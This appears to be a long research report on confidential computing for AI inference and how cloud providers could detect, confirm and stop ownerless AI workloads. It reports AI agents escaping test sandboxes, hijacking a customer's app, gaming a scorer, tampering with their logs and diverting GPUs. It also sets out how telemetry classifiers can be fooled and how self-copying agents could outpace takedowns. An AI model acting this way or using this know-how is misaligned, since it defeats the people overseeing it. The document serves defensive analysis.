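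Everyone relies on this program not to leak data, so Pattern Labs and Anthropic want every party to be able to read its source code. The parties also need to know that the running program came from that code, because a party that compiled it alone could add a leak. One solution is a reproducible build, in which each party compiles the code separately and checks that the results are identical.

In Apple's Private Cloud Compute, a working service introduced in 2024, an iPhone checks that a server is running software listed in a public log, then encrypts its request with that server's public key. The load balancers that pass requests to free servers therefore cannot read them. A relay run by another company hides the phone's internet address. The server deletes the data after answering, and it has no remote login or general-purpose logging, so Apple's administrators have no ordinary access to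 it. They receive only a short list of metrics chosen in advance.

In 2026 Apple extended its Private Cloud Compute service to Google's data centres, using Intel TDX and NVIDIA GPUs. Apple built its newest models with technology from Google's Gemini, but the two companies also compete in phones. Apple's *Expanding Private Cloud Compute* explains that the company supplements confidential computing with a tamper-evident record of every Google server in the service, and requires attestation from at least two independent vendors for the most sensitive components. Google Cloud adds that the companies developed open-source host software that outsiders can inspect. These measures go well beyond an ordinary CVM, and few tenants could persuade Google to provide them. Apple planned to phase in the full protections during a preview over the summer.

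Cohere's encrypted version of Model Vault, launched on 16 September 2026 and still in beta, gives business customers a similar arrangement. The CVM generates a key when it starts, according to Cohere's *Encryption & Key Management*, and the customer's software uses that key to encrypt each prompt. Cohere's *Security Model* lists Cohere's staff, the cloud provider, the server-management software, the network and other tenants as unable to read prompts or answers. Cohere can still see which model a customer uses, how busy that model is, and the timing and size of requests. The company acknowledges that side channels and physical attacks remain risks.

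| System | Who should be unable to read prompts and answers? | Who should be unable to read the weights? |
|---|---|---|
| Pattern Labs and Anthropic's blueprint | The provider and the model's owner | The provider and users; for the most dangerous models, the owner too |
| Apple's Private Cloud Compute | Apple, its administrators and, in Google's data centres, Google | Not among Apple's five core requirements |
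| Cohere's encrypted Model Vault | Cohere, the cloud provider and other tenants | Not part of Cohere's stated goal |

### Stolen weights and ownerless copies

The AI safety case for confidential computing is about protecting model weights from theft. RAND (2024), in a study of how to secure weights, cites reported training costs of $78 million for GPT-4 and nearly $200 million for Google's Gemini Ultra, but puts the cost of running a copy of a model at under half a cent per thousand tokens. A thief who had the weights and knew or worked out the model's architecture could use the model without the developer's monitoring or restrictions, and the developer could not switch it off.

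*Bare Minimum Mitigations for Autonomous AI Development* (2025) warns that dangerous capabilities could spread through stolen models and models that copy themselves out of a developer's control. Police can look for a person who steals a model and runs it. But a copy has no owner if the thief loses control of it, or if the AI made the copy itself and rented a machine to run on.

Confidential computing blocks some of these routes, because a thief who controls the host would still have to break the TEE or gain access to the key service. *private ai clouds are the future of inference* points out that the same protection secures the model weights and keeps users' prompts private, so one investment protects both.

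RAND interviewed 32 security experts who disagreed about a great deal, but confidential computing was one of two points of "overwhelming agreement". They thought it would be a major improvement, though it was not ready for production in mid-2024. RAND includes it in the top two of its five security levels, the fourth of which is meant to stop most ordinary operations by leading state-backed hackers. According to Pattern Labs and Anthropic, RAND also expects the TEE to resist physical attacks at that level. Intel and AMD exclude many of those attacks from their threat models, so their current CVMs probably fall short of the standard unless the data centre is well guarded.

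Work on tying AI weights to particular hardware is at an early stage. *A new open standard locks AI weights to approved hardware* (Pogorelec, 2026) reports on the Weight Custody Manifest, a standard from the company OPAQUE. The standard's public demonstration used synthetic evidence instead of attestation from real chips.

An AI that tries to copy itself out is a different problem, because it is already inside the protected machine. Memory encryption stops the host from reading the machine's memory, but it doesn't stop software inside from sending data out. The blueprint therefore restricts the program to a narrow channel and forbids it to send decrypted weights through that channel. RAND also suggests hardware limits on how fast data can leave. At one megabyte per second, copying out a one-terabyte model would take more than 11 days, which would give the developer time to notice. RAND's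 experts were sharply divided on whether such limits work without harming normal use.

### Where weight protection stops

RAND notes that securing particular copies of a model no longer has any value once its developer has published it. An ownerless workload could download such a model and run it in a rented CVM. The technology that developers use to prevent theft would then hide a freely downloaded copy from the provider.

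Protecting the rented machine also doesn't help if the weights leak through the developer's own systems. They may exist unencrypted before the developer prepares them for the cloud, and insecure backups can survive for years. Pattern Labs and Anthropic suggest either destroying the unencrypted copies or training inside a TEE from the start. RAND's experts disagreed about how many people should be authorised to access the weights, with some insisting on a few dozen at most. An AI agent working with an employee's credentials could also count as one of those with access.

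RAND cites leaks of models from Meta in 2023 and Mistral in 2024. Neither leak is known to have involved a cloud provider's staff or machines. Two cases are too few to show where the next theft will come from, but they don't suggest that the provider is the weakest point.

A model can also cause harm without anyone stealing it. An AI agent with an account and a budget for legitimate work could rent another machine, install a small program there and have that program call the original model through its normal paid interface. The weights would stay where they are, and every request would be authorised. RAND's study does not cover misuse of legitimate interfaces.

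Privacy features could make this misuse harder to catch. RAND's third security level calls for the developer to monitor queries, both automatically and by hand, and block malicious ones. An operator that cannot read prompts could still run an automatic filter inside the TEE, but its staff could not review a suspicious conversation unless the design let the filter send it out. A developer therefore has a safety reason to encrypt the weights so that the host cannot read them, while keeping the prompts readable to itself. The blueprint allows this combination because it treats the two protections as independent.

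### Should a provider be able to look?

The civil liberties argument against inspection is that a provider that can read a suspect's machine can read everyone's. People tell AI systems about their illnesses, their legal troubles and their politics. If the provider keeps a way to read those conversations, dishonest employees, attackers with stolen passwords and any government with power over the provider may be able to use it too.

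Apple takes a strict version of this position. One of its requirements is "non-targetability", which means that an attacker who wants one user's data should have to attempt a broad attack on the whole system, which would probably be noticed. This also rules out secretly searching one user's requests under a court order. Moxie Marlinspike, who co-founded the encrypted messenger Signal, has built an AI assistant called Confer on similar principles. It does all its processing inside a TEE, where the operator can't access the data. Apple and Marlinspike both sell or promote privacy, but the argument for shutting out the provider doesn't depend on their motives.

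The counterargument is that providers can find some abuse only by inspecting what customers store and run. Microsoft, for example, learned of the surveillance recordings on Azure from a newspaper whose sources had information that Microsoft could not see. Two tenants can rent the same hardware and use the same amount of power while one translates documents and the other commits fraud, and nobody may complain about the fraud until much later.

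This reply is a much stronger argument for searching one machine when there is already evidence against it than for scanning every machine. But if a provider could open CVMs even in the rare justified case, its other customers would no longer have the guarantee they paid for. MIRI's *On TEEs for Privacy-Preserving Monitoring in AI Governance* considers a compromise in which the monitoring itself runs inside protected hardware.

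If a workload has no owner, searching it wouldn't violate an owner's privacy, though it may hold other people's data. But the provider can't know that a machine has no owner without looking inside or finding evidence elsewhere.

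## What can the provider still see and do?

The provider of a confidential machine cannot read its memory, but it still bills for the machine, supplies its electricity, carries its traffic and can switch it off. Most records of these activities remain available to the provider in confidential mode, and Heim and colleagues argued that such records could reveal what type of computation a tenant runs and how much computing it uses.

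### What survives encryption

| Signal | What it can reveal about a language model workload | What it cannot reveal |
|---|---|---|
| Account and payment records | The name and payment method the tenant gave, and the account's other machines | Whether the name is real, or whether anyone still directs the work |
| Machine type and hours | Roughly the largest model that would fit, and the most computing the tenant could have done | Whether the tenant runs a language model at all |
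| Power draw | When the hardware is busy, and perhaps whether it is training a model | Which model is running, or what it reads and writes |
| Network destinations and volumes | Which services the machine contacts, when, and how much data it exchanges with them | The content of encrypted traffic |
| Disk activity | When the machine reads or writes, and how much, which may hint at the model's size | The content of a disk that only the tenant can decrypt |

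The machine type sets a loose upper limit on the model's size. A B200 GPU has about 183 gigabytes of usable memory, according to Asad and Grunseid. If each of a model's learned numbers takes one byte, the largest model that fits has somewhat fewer than 183 billion, because working data also takes up memory. A tenant that compresses the numbers to half a byte each could fit a model about twice as large.

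Disk activity can help narrow down what the tenant is running. Software that runs a language model normally reads the weights from disk once, when it starts, and the host handles that read even if it can't decrypt the data. A 60-gigabyte read followed by very little disk activity would fit a compressed model with 120 billion parameters, but it would also fit a large database that the tenant keeps in memory.

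The provider can learn little about a model's workload from the volume of network traffic, because text is compact. At about four characters per token, a model that writes 100 tokens a second produces only around 400 bytes a second. The initial download of the model would be much easier to notice.

Network destinations are probably more useful. *Signals in the Noise* (2026), a study of how to detect AI systems that have escaped human control, rates traces in computing infrastructure as the most promising evidence for anyone with access to the right data. Its examples include unusual bills, cryptocurrency payments and traffic to companies that sell access to AI models.

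Traffic to those companies matters because an ownerless agent may not need a GPU. It could run only a small controlling program on a cheap rented machine and buy its answers from a commercial AI service. *Signals in the Noise* notes that buying them under a pseudonym is currently possible. That machine's power readings would be almost useless, but it would keep contacting the AI service, which has its own account records and possibly the prompts.

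Many legitimate applications contact the same services, so a destination alone doesn't show that a workload has no owner. If the tenant sends all its traffic through a relay, the provider sees only the relay's address.

### What the power draw shows

Asad and Grunseid found that confidential mode doesn't increase a GPU's energy use, and sometimes reduces it slightly because the GPU spends more time waiting for data. Research on the power draw of ordinary machines should therefore mostly apply to confidential ones too.

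*From Servers to Sites* (2026) describes how a GPU running a language model switches rapidly between three states. It draws the most power while reading a prompt, less while writing the answer, and the least when idle. An AI agent working alone might produce a recognisable pattern of power use, with idle periods while it waits for a web page or another program, but a company's coding assistant would produce much the same pattern.

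Power draw is a poor guide to which model is running. *WattGPU* (2026) measured 42 language models on several kinds of GPU and found that, at full load, most GPUs draw close to their rated maximum whichever model they run. The remaining differences were hard to predict. The study's software scored 0.33 at ranking the models by power draw, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect.

Training is easier to recognise than inference, the use of a trained model to produce answers, because training repeats the same step thousands of times, which makes its power draw rise and fall at a regular rate. *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power* (2026) simulated both. Power draw fluctuated more during inference, but the fluctuations had no regular rate and spread across a wide range of frequencies. The training signal stood out from its background about ten times as sharply. The test was fairly hard because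 the simulation deliberately made inference a strong source of interference, but it used modelled power draw rather than readings from a real data centre.

### Can telemetry identify a workload?

*Open Problems in Technical AI Governance* (Reuel, Bucknall and colleagues, 2025) lists the classification of computing workloads as an unsolved problem. *Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry* (Rahman and Tajdari, 2026) has since tested how well a classifier can recognise training, including training that someone has tried to hide.

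They carried out 1,404 runs on nine NVIDIA GPU models, ranging from a laptop chip to the B200. Of these, 867 were AI training, 352 were inference, and 185 were other work such as scientific simulation, cryptocurrency mining and video rendering. Once a second, they recorded nine readings from each GPU:

- how busy its cores and its memory were
- how much memory was in use
- its power draw and temperature
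- the clock speeds of its cores and its memory
- how much data it sent and how much it received

None of these readings includes the model or its data. The software divided the readings into 30-second stretches and calculated 166 statistics for each, such as averages and signs of repetition. A classifier then used the statistics to decide whether the GPU was training a model.

It was right 98.2% of the time. It recognised 98.9% of the training (its recall) and wrongly flagged 3.06% of the other work (its false positive rate). Five seconds of readings worked almost as well as 30. The patterns over time mattered, because a simpler measure of how a program uses the hardware put 101 of 286 inference set-ups in the same range as training.

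Rahman and Tajdari then spent five rounds disguising training as other work and retraining the classifier to detect it. The classifier averaged 92.2% accuracy on types of disguise it had not been given examples of. In the last round, they used their knowledge of how the classifier worked to design the disguises. Its accuracy on these was 43 to 87% without examples, so at worst it missed more than half of the training. Once it was given examples, it detected all of them. A provider would therefore have good reason to keep its classifier secret and update it often.

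The classifier did best on jobs that used several GPUs, where it detected at least 99.6% of the training even when the disguise was new to it. But Rahman and Tajdari used at most eight GPUs in one server, and they did not test inference services that answer many users at once. Those services are common in data centres, and it is unclear how often the classifier would mistake them for training.

The study's classifier detects training, but an ownerless AI agent may only run inference, which is a larger problem for anyone trying to find one. Even a perfect version of the classifier would label such an agent "not training", along with every chatbot and video renderer in the data centre. It could help only if the agent also trained models, for instance to improve itself.

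Telling different kinds of inference apart seems to require more detailed data. Rahman and Tajdari cite an earlier system called WAVE, which identified families of inference workload with 87 to 93% accuracy. It used the GPU's performance counters, which record in detail how the chip executes each small program. Collecting that data increased the running time by 1,200 to 5,300%. Regardless of the slowdown, a provider couldn't use this method on a confidential machine, because NVIDIA disables those counters in confidential mode.

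### Which readings can the host get for itself?

The study also assumes that the readings are trustworthy. Rahman and Tajdari took all nine from NVIDIA's management library, which gets them through the GPU's driver. They assume that a cloud tenant controls its own programs but not the operating system underneath. That is reasonable for an ordinary rented container, but in a confidential virtual machine the tenant controls both the operating system and the driver, so it could report false readings or none.

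The host can't simply run a second driver, because only the driver inside the virtual machine has access to a GPU assigned to that machine (Nertney and Mandakolathur, 2025, *NVIDIA Secure AI with Blackwell and Hopper GPUs*). NVIDIA (2025) tells operators not to install the GPU driver on the host, where a placeholder driver normally hides the GPU from the host's operating system.

This gap also exists for an ordinary virtual machine with a whole GPU assigned to it, because that machine runs its own driver too. But the provider could read an ordinary machine's memory to check whether the driver's reports were accurate.

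The provider's best independent source of information is the baseboard management controller, a small separate computer on the server's motherboard that lets staff monitor and control the server remotely. NVIDIA's *Redfish API* lists what operators can read this way on the company's own DGX servers. On the B200 version, this includes each GPU's power draw, temperature and total energy use, and the whole server's power draw. Collecting these readings doesn't involve the tenant's driver.

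NVIDIA's documentation doesn't make clear how many GPU readings remain available in confidential mode. According to Nertney and Mandakolathur, the GPU in this mode blocks any management route that could expose the tenant's data, and limits the other routes to an anonymous "card health-only level of detail". They don't say which readings count as health. Power and temperature probably do, because an operator needs them to keep the server from overheating.

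| Reading in the study | Can the host of a confidential machine get it independently? |
|---|---|
| Power draw | Probably, through the management controller |
| Temperature | Probably, through the management controller |
| How busy the cores and memory are | NVIDIA documents no way to do so |
| Amount of memory in use | NVIDIA documents no way to do so |
| Clock speeds of the cores and memory | NVIDIA documents no way to do so |
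| Data sent and received | Perhaps roughly, since the encrypted data passes through memory the host can read |

Even without readings from the GPU, the provider could measure the server's electricity use. *TokenPowerBench* (2025) takes this measurement from the management controller or a metered power unit in the rack, and finds that GPUs typically account for over 60% of the energy used. Rahman and Tajdari found that one desktop computer's GPU readings correlated strongly with those from a smart plug at the wall. The plug also detected heavy work on the main processor that the GPU readings missed. The method is less useful on a server shared by several tenants, because the meter measures their combined power draw.

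Rahman and Tajdari describe their result as a minimum, since a monitor with more information than theirs should do at least as well. This minimum doesn't apply to the host of a confidential machine, which has less information. Power readings alone might still reveal a large training run that nobody had tried to hide, but the study didn't test the classifier with only power and temperature data.

Profiling tools don't help the provider see more, because they need the disabled performance counters. Nertney and Mandakolathur describe a separate developer mode that turns the counters back on, but the attestation report shows when a GPU is in that mode, so a careful tenant would notice. Side channels, such as the pattern of memory pages a machine reads, can sometimes reveal more, but they depend on the tenant's hardware and software.

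### Stopping a machine without looking inside

The provider can stop a confidential machine even if it doesn't know what the machine is doing. Nertney and Mandakolathur say that confidential mode does not protect against this, and note that no software can prevent a hypervisor from cutting off a machine's network or its GPU's power.

Operators can already shut down a server without any response from the tenant's software. NVIDIA's *Redfish APIs Support*, a guide to the DGX B200, gives the command that forces the whole server off through the management controller. If several tenants share the server, the provider would normally use the hypervisor to stop only the suspect's virtual machine.

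A less drastic option is to block the network, which would leave an AI system running but unable to pay for more machines, contact anyone or copy itself elsewhere. Another is to lower a GPU's power limit, which slows down demanding work. In an example from NVIDIA, the permitted range for one GPU is 200 to 1,000 watts. The documentation doesn't specify whether operators can still change the limit in confidential mode.

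Shutting down the machine or resetting the GPU destroys the keys to its memory, making any evidence there unreadable. If investigators hope to gain access later, the provider should probably block the network first and leave the machine running. The provider would then have to keep expensive hardware occupied while they worked, possibly without being paid for it.

Suspension is also limited because it stops the machine but not copies at other providers. A workload designed to survive the loss of one machine might restart elsewhere within minutes. If an AI system has only one machine, suspension could be enough to end the threat.

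A provider can stop a machine without seeing inside it, so encryption doesn't protect an ownerless workload once the provider has identified it. The provider still has to decide which machines to stop. AWS's terms require a "reasonable" determination for immediate suspension, and a statistical alarm that is usually wrong might not meet that standard.

### How often would an alarm be right?

Rare targets make even an accurate detector produce mostly false alarms. Suppose that a provider had a detector of ownerless inference with the same error rates that Rahman and Tajdari measured for training. Suppose also that the provider had 100,000 tenants, 20 of them ownerless AI workloads. Both numbers are invented for the example. The detector would flag:

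- 98.9% of the 20 ownerless workloads, or about 20
- 3.06% of the 99,980 other tenants, or about 3,060

That makes about 3,080 alarms, of which 0.6% would be real. In the study, 97.4% of the alarms were correct, mainly because training was so common in the data. The detector in the example has the same error rates, but only one tenant in 5,000 is doing what it is meant to detect.

Reducing the false positive rate would help much more than improving the recall, which is already close to 100%.

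| False positive rate | Tenants flagged | Ownerless workloads among them | Share of alarms that are real |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3.06% | About 3,080 | About 20 | 0.6% |
| 0.1% | About 120 | About 20 | 17% |
| 0.02% | About 40 | About 20 | 50% |

For half of its alarms to be correct, the detector would need a false positive rate about 150 times lower than the study's. Watching each tenant for longer could remove some false positives, because a chance resemblance is unlikely to last for days. But a legitimate tenant whose normal work resembles the target would keep setting off the alarm.

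That is a serious problem here, because an AI agent with an owner and one without could run the same model on the same software, and their GPUs would then produce nearly identical readings. A real detector would have to rely on other evidence, such as payments and network destinations, and would probably do worse than the one in the example.

The provider therefore needs a way to confirm each alarm. On ordinary machines, it could in principle scan all 3,080 suspects' memory automatically. On confidential machines, it would have to investigate from outside. If each case took an hour, the whole list would take one person well over a year. If the provider skipped this step and suspended everyone on the list, possibly including hospitals or banks, it would cut off about 155 legitimate tenants for each ownerless workload it stopped.

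Combining signals would shorten the list of suspects. Suppose a check of account records caught 95% of the ownerless workloads and wrongly flagged 5% of legitimate tenants, with errors independent of the first detector's. Applying it to the 3,080 suspects would leave about 19 ownerless workloads and 153 legitimate tenants. The provider could investigate these 172 cases by hand, but if it suspended them all without investigating, about eight in nine of the suspensions would still be mistakes.

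## What do defenders lose when hunting an ownerless AI workload?

Encryption hides most of the evidence inside the machine from defenders. They can still find the account and switch the machine off, but they will have a harder time confirming what was running and finding any copies elsewhere. As far as the public record shows, nobody has had to do this for a real ownerless workload.

### Has anyone found one?

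As of early December 2026, there appears to be no documented case of an ownerless AI workload on rented machines. *Clarifying types of rogue AI activity* (Sourbut, 2026) divides rogue AI activity into four types. AI systems have already done two of these, breaking into other people's computers and breaking out of the environments meant to contain them. The other two, full escape and infiltration as an insider, were still hypothetical in October.

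The closest case to an ownerless AI workload happened in July 2026. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) describes how AI agents under test escaped their isolated machines and attacked Hugging Face, an online library of AI models and datasets. Along the way, one agent took over a customer's application on Modal, an AI cloud platform, and kept it as a base for later attacks. The agents had obtained computing capacity that nobody gave them, but they weren't ownerless, because OpenAI was running them. It began stopping their test runs on 19 July.

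Other incidents in 2026 also had a known operator. The law firm Allens (2026) notes that Alibaba researchers reported an experimental agent, ROME, diverting GPUs during training. Fortune (2026) reports that agents being tested at the UK's AI Security Institute created fake profiles, attacked service providers and then wiped the evidence.

Spore.fun, an experiment that began in 2024, comes closer in one respect, because its agents run in trusted execution environments, which let an agent generate keys that even the person who deployed it cannot extract. According to *Agent Inheritance Protocol* (2026), the agents hold their own cryptocurrency wallets, launch tokens to pay their running costs and create successor agents. But *A hybrid marketplace of ideas* (2025) identifies the experiment's developer as Marvin Tong of Phala, the confidential-computing company where Yin and Wang work, so defenders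 could contact him about it.

The lack of a documented case is only weak evidence that none exists. Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face*, reports that OpenAI did not learn of its own agents' break-in until a week later. An AI system with no owner that did no obvious damage could go unnoticed for much longer.

### One case on two machines

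Suppose an AI agent runs an openly published language model on a rented GPU machine. It opened the account under a false name, pays in cryptocurrency and has copies at three other providers. It makes its money by fraud, and a victim complains to the provider.

The table compares an ordinary machine that the provider can read with a well-configured confidential one, whose disk key the provider cannot use.

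| Step | Ordinary machine | Confidential machine | Loss to defenders |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Receive a lead | A complaint, network records or occasionally a memory scan | A complaint or network records | Small |
| 2. Find the account | Match the internet address and time to a machine and its account | The same | None |
| 3. Confirm what is running | Read the model, its instructions and its recent activity | Infer the activity from payments, traffic and power use | Large |
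| 4. Preserve evidence | Copy the memory and disk in readable form | Save the provider's own records and a copy of the encrypted disk | Large |
| 5. Stop it | Shut down the machine or block its network | The same | None |
| 6. Trace other copies | Follow the addresses and passwords found inside, as well as outside records | Follow outside records alone | Potentially the largest |

The victim can supply an internet address and a time without any access to the attacker's machine. In July, Hugging Face noticed an intrusion on its own servers. It published its *Security incident disclosure* (2026) on 16 July, four days before OpenAI connected the attack to its agents.

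The address may lead to an innocent tenant whose machine the agent hijacked, as it did on Modal. The provider could then ask that customer to open the machine or hand over the logs. Encryption would matter much less in this case, because somebody who held the keys would want to help. It hinders defenders mainly on machines that the AI rented for itself.

Encryption doesn't affect step five, but the order of the steps matters more on a confidential machine. The provider can copy an ordinary machine's memory before switching it off, but shutting down a confidential machine quickly gives up the small chance of reading its memory later.

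### What the memory and disk could reveal

The model's weights would be the easiest thing to identify. An investigator could hash the weight files on the disk and compare them with hashes of published models. This works only for an exact copy, since compressing or retraining a model changes the hash. If no hash matches, the investigator could compare samples of the weights with those of published models, because light retraining usually leaves most weights close to their original values.

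A model's weights are harder to match in memory because the software that runs the model may rearrange them. Google Cloud already searches memory for patterns typical of cryptocurrency miners, as well as for exact hashes, and a provider might be able to build a similar search for well-known models. A match would give defenders some idea of what the agent could do, but it wouldn't show that the agent had no owner, since thousands of legitimate tenants may run the same model.

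Defenders would learn more about that from the agent's instructions and recent conversations, which might include orders from a person or a plan that the agent wrote for itself. In the July case, OpenAI gave two research organisations, METR and Redwood Research, about 1,300 transcripts that included the agents' reasoning. The transcripts showed that the agents already had a way to produce the test answers, although press accounts had described the attack as an attempt to cheat on the test. As Forlini explains, the agents were mainly trying to learn how the automatic scorer worked so that they could trick it into accepting those answers. Hugging Face's servers could record what the agents took, but probably not why.

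An ordinary machine gives defenders better evidence about ownership than an encrypted one, but even its records might not prove that an agent is ownerless. *Self-Sovereign Agent* (Qu, Zhao et al., 2026) uses the term "launch-and-detach" for an agent that carries on without direction from its developer. If the developer had been silent for months, the machine's memory could look the same whether they were still collecting the profits, had lost interest or had died.

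Defenders may lose access to logs that help them reconstruct what an agent did. Hugging Face recovered about 17,600 of the attacker's actions from logs that the agent had left on a code sandbox, an isolated environment for running programs. If the agent had stored those logs on a disk that only its own confidential machine could open, the machine's host could not have supplied a readable copy, and investigators would have had to rely on the victims' records.

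An AI can also falsify its logs. The agents in July ran a large project to tamper with records of their own actions, according to METR and Redwood. Memory is probably harder to fake, because a running program needs its real instructions, passwords and addresses to work.

The most useful things to find in the machine's memory would be passwords to other cloud accounts and the addresses of other machines, which could help investigators trace the agent's copies. The memory might also contain the key to the agent's cryptocurrency wallet. Qu, Zhao and colleagues point out that whoever has the key controls the money, so investigators with legal authority could use the key to seize the funds. That might leave the copies unable to pay for their machines.

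If software inside an ordinary machine encrypts the disk, it keeps the disk key in memory while it runs, so a provider that copies the memory can usually decrypt the disk too. Encrypting the memory therefore keeps investigators from reading either one.

### What responders would ask for

In 2025, the research organisation RAND ran an exercise four times with current and former US officials and policy analysts, who played the president's senior national security advisers. In the scenario, a cyberattack had hit robots, vehicles and utilities and killed 26 people in Los Angeles. A week later in the game, the players learned that uncontrolled AI agents were responsible and were spreading through computer systems worldwide.

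The players most wanted to know who had launched the attack. *Infinite Potential* (Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues, 2025) reports that the best responses to different culprits were incompatible. The players would have treated an attack by China as an act of war and prepared for a confrontation over Taiwan. If a rogue AI was responsible, they wanted China's help to lock down networks before the AI spread.

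They also wanted to know whether the attack was deliberate and whether more were coming, and to capture copies of the AI model for analysis. They expected the government to need information from the owners and operators of affected networks, because it could do little monitoring of its own.

A provider that can read the machine's memory might help with all of this, because the memory could contain the model, its instructions and a list of future targets. If the machine is confidential, the provider could offer only account records, traffic volumes and an encrypted disk. These might still identify a culprit if the attacker had been careless with payments, but they would reveal little about the AI's intentions or abilities.

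The exercise shows what experienced people would ask for, but it didn't test whether getting it would have changed the outcome. Many players thought an effective response might be nearly impossible once the agents had spread that far. Some of the measures they favoured, such as isolating data centres that might be compromised, made sense regardless of who was responsible.

Vermeer (2025), in *Evaluating Select Global Technical Options for Countering a Rogue AI*, another RAND study, considers more drastic measures against an AI that has spread worldwide and threatens a catastrophe. The three options are nuclear explosions in space to disable electronics, a shutdown of the internet, and AI programs that would compete with the rogue AI for computers or delete it. Vermeer finds none of them reliable:

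- **Nuclear explosions:** Covering a tenth of the Earth's land with a strong enough electromagnetic pulse would take about 150 detonations. Buildings would shield many computers, and other countries could mistake the explosions for a nuclear attack.
- **Internet shutdown:** The internet has too many alternative routes to disconnect completely, and a partial shutdown would only contain the AI.
- **AI programs:** These might do less damage, but they are speculative and could themselves get out of control.

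The study deliberately leaves out local measures, such as cutting power to data centres, though Vermeer considers them likely to be critical to the overall strategy. Vermeer concludes that governments would have to rely heavily on fast, coordinated action with partners. Encryption doesn't stop a provider from cutting the power, but responders need to know which machines or data centres to shut down. If they can't trace the copies, they may have to shut down far more than necessary.

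### Why the loss could be serious

The loss matters most when an AI can replace its copies. Qu, Zhao and colleagues point out that an agent tied to one machine stops when that machine stops, however much money it has. An agent that can rent new machines and copy itself to them persists if it creates copies faster than defenders remove them:

λ<sub>spawn</sub> > λ<sub>takedown</sub>

Here λ<sub>spawn</sub> is the rate at which new copies start and λ<sub>takedown</sub> is the rate at which defenders stop them. Suppose each copy starts another every 10 days on average, and defenders take an average of 7 days to find and stop each one. The number of copies would halve about every 16 days. If encrypted memory slowed tracing and raised the defenders' average to 14 days, the number would instead double about every 24 days.

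These figures are invented, but the delay is plausible. A password found in memory might lead investigators to the next machine within minutes. Without it, they may have to wait the usual 10 days in the EU for another provider's records. *Strengthening Emergency Preparedness and Response for AI Loss of Control Incidents*, a RAND study by Somani, Friedman and colleagues (2025), warns that containment may fail if an AI gains control of significant resources before anyone detects it.

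Records from outside a confidential machine might not replace what its memory would show. Hugging Face found that its attacker sent commands through ordinary public web services. The host might therefore see only encrypted traffic to a website that thousands of other tenants use, while the machine's memory could contain the specific page or account that carried the commands. METR and Redwood identified about 1,200 agents that had used one improvised message board, so finding a board like that from a single machine could expose many others.

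In July, investigators also had help from OpenAI, which found the connection in its own systems, had the agents' transcripts and could stop the test runs. They wouldn't get that help in an ownerless case, and the only full record of what the agents were doing might be on the machines themselves.

Better confirmation would also protect innocent customers. Suspending the hijacked application on Modal would have cut off a legitimate user who was already a victim. Reading the memory wouldn't always be conclusive, but it could quickly clear many of the ordinary businesses that set off false alarms.

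### Why it may matter little

Providers rarely inspected ordinary machines, so defenders lose less to encryption than they would if providers read every suspect's machine. The loss is probably smallest at AWS, whose Nitro design already prevents its staff from reading the memory of ordinary machines.

In July, Hugging Face detected activity on its own servers, and an alert about unusual use of credentials led OpenAI to its agents. Neither discovery depended on a cloud provider reading memory, and similar evidence would have existed if the attacking machine had been confidential. An agent that harmed nobody and left no suspicious records would be hard to find on an ordinary machine too.

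An ownerless AI may also run without confidential computing. If it breaks into other people's machines, it is limited to whatever protection they already have, and if it rents the cheapest GPUs, confidential mode may not be available. Defenders might need to reach only one unprotected copy to learn where the others are. The AI could limit this by giving each copy the addresses of only a few others, but the copies would then have more trouble coordinating and replacing each other.

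Inspection can also come too late. Hugging Face's attacker worked across many short-lived sandboxes, and a machine that runs for ten minutes may be gone before anyone complains. Its memory is then lost whether or not it was encrypted, so when investigating such machines, records that the provider collects automatically are more useful than the ability to inspect memory later.

The argument that AI systems can't yet sustain a network of copies is getting weaker. In April 2026, Qu, Zhao and colleagues found little evidence that agents could support themselves financially for long, citing a 2.5% success rate on the Remote Labor Index, a test based on real freelance projects. By November, Anthropic reported 41.3% for Claude Fable 5.2 on the same test. An ownerless agent couldn't simply download that model, and completing a project doesn't guarantee a profit, but the 2.5% score is no longer good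 evidence that agents can't support themselves.

Evidence about copying has also become outdated quickly. In June, *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* (2026) described replication onto outside infrastructure as out of reach, based on tests from 2025. A month later, OpenAI's agents were running their own code on dozens of Hugging Face's servers. Running code on outside servers is one of the skills replication requires, though it is easier than moving a whole model there and paying to keep it running.

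For now, the loss is probably small. The known incidents had operators, victims supplied good leads, and most of the inspection that encryption prevents wasn't happening anyway. The loss would become much more serious if AI agents could pay for their own copies and confidential machines became the default, because an agent would then get the protection without seeking it out. Defenders could still stop each machine they found, but they would have more trouble finding the rest before the agent started replacements.

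## Can a workload be checked without showing it to the provider?

A provider might not need to read a confidential machine's memory if it could get a trustworthy answer to a narrower question, such as whether the machine runs approved software. There are three main ways to do this: the provider can compare the machine's measurement with an approved list, a protected monitor can search the machine and report only what it finds, or the tenant can prove a particular fact about its workload. Most of this technology exists to protect tenants or to reassure users of AI services. Looking for ownerless AI workloads would be a new use, and the technology is poorly suited to it.

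### Approved measurements

An approved list would work like this:

1. The provider, or an organisation it trusts, examines some software images and records the measurement of each one it approves.
2. The tenant chooses an approved image or submits its own for approval.
3. The machine starts, and the hardware signs a report that contains its measurement.
4. The provider checks the report against the list and connects the machine to the network only if it finds a match.

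The provider loads the first software itself, so it could check that software without attestation. Attestation is more useful for software that the machine loads later. *Attestable Audit* (Imamura, 2026) describes how to check this later software. Linux can hash each file that the machine opens and record the hashes in a tamper-evident log. A checker can then allow or deny particular files, for instance to block known malware.

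The other way applies to confidential containers. When the machine starts, the host supplies a policy that lists the permitted containers. A program inside the machine blocks any others, and the attestation report includes the policy's hash. A provider could use this to enforce its own list if it first confirmed that the machine contained that program.

Checking a workload against a list of approved hashes reveals little about the tenant, since the provider learns which approved software is running but sees none of the data. But a hash identifies a program without describing it. Imamura notes that when the software is secret, the checker can't calculate the expected hash and has to trust whoever supplies it. Every software update also produces a new hash, so somebody would have to keep approving new versions.

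Rented machines are also meant to run whatever their tenants want, and *Two-Way Confidential VMs (2cVM)* (2026) points out that a full virtual machine keeps loading drivers and programs after launch. A strict list of approved programs would shut out every developer who writes new software. A list of banned programs would be less restrictive, but an AI agent that can write its own code could easily evade it.

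### The hospital and the ownerless agent

Suppose a provider approves an image containing Linux, a GPU driver and the model-serving program vLLM. A hospital rents a confidential machine, starts this image and loads a language model to summarise patients' notes. An ownerless agent starts the same image on another machine and uses it to write fraudulent emails. The models and prompts arrive after launch, so the two machines have the same measurement and the provider admits both.

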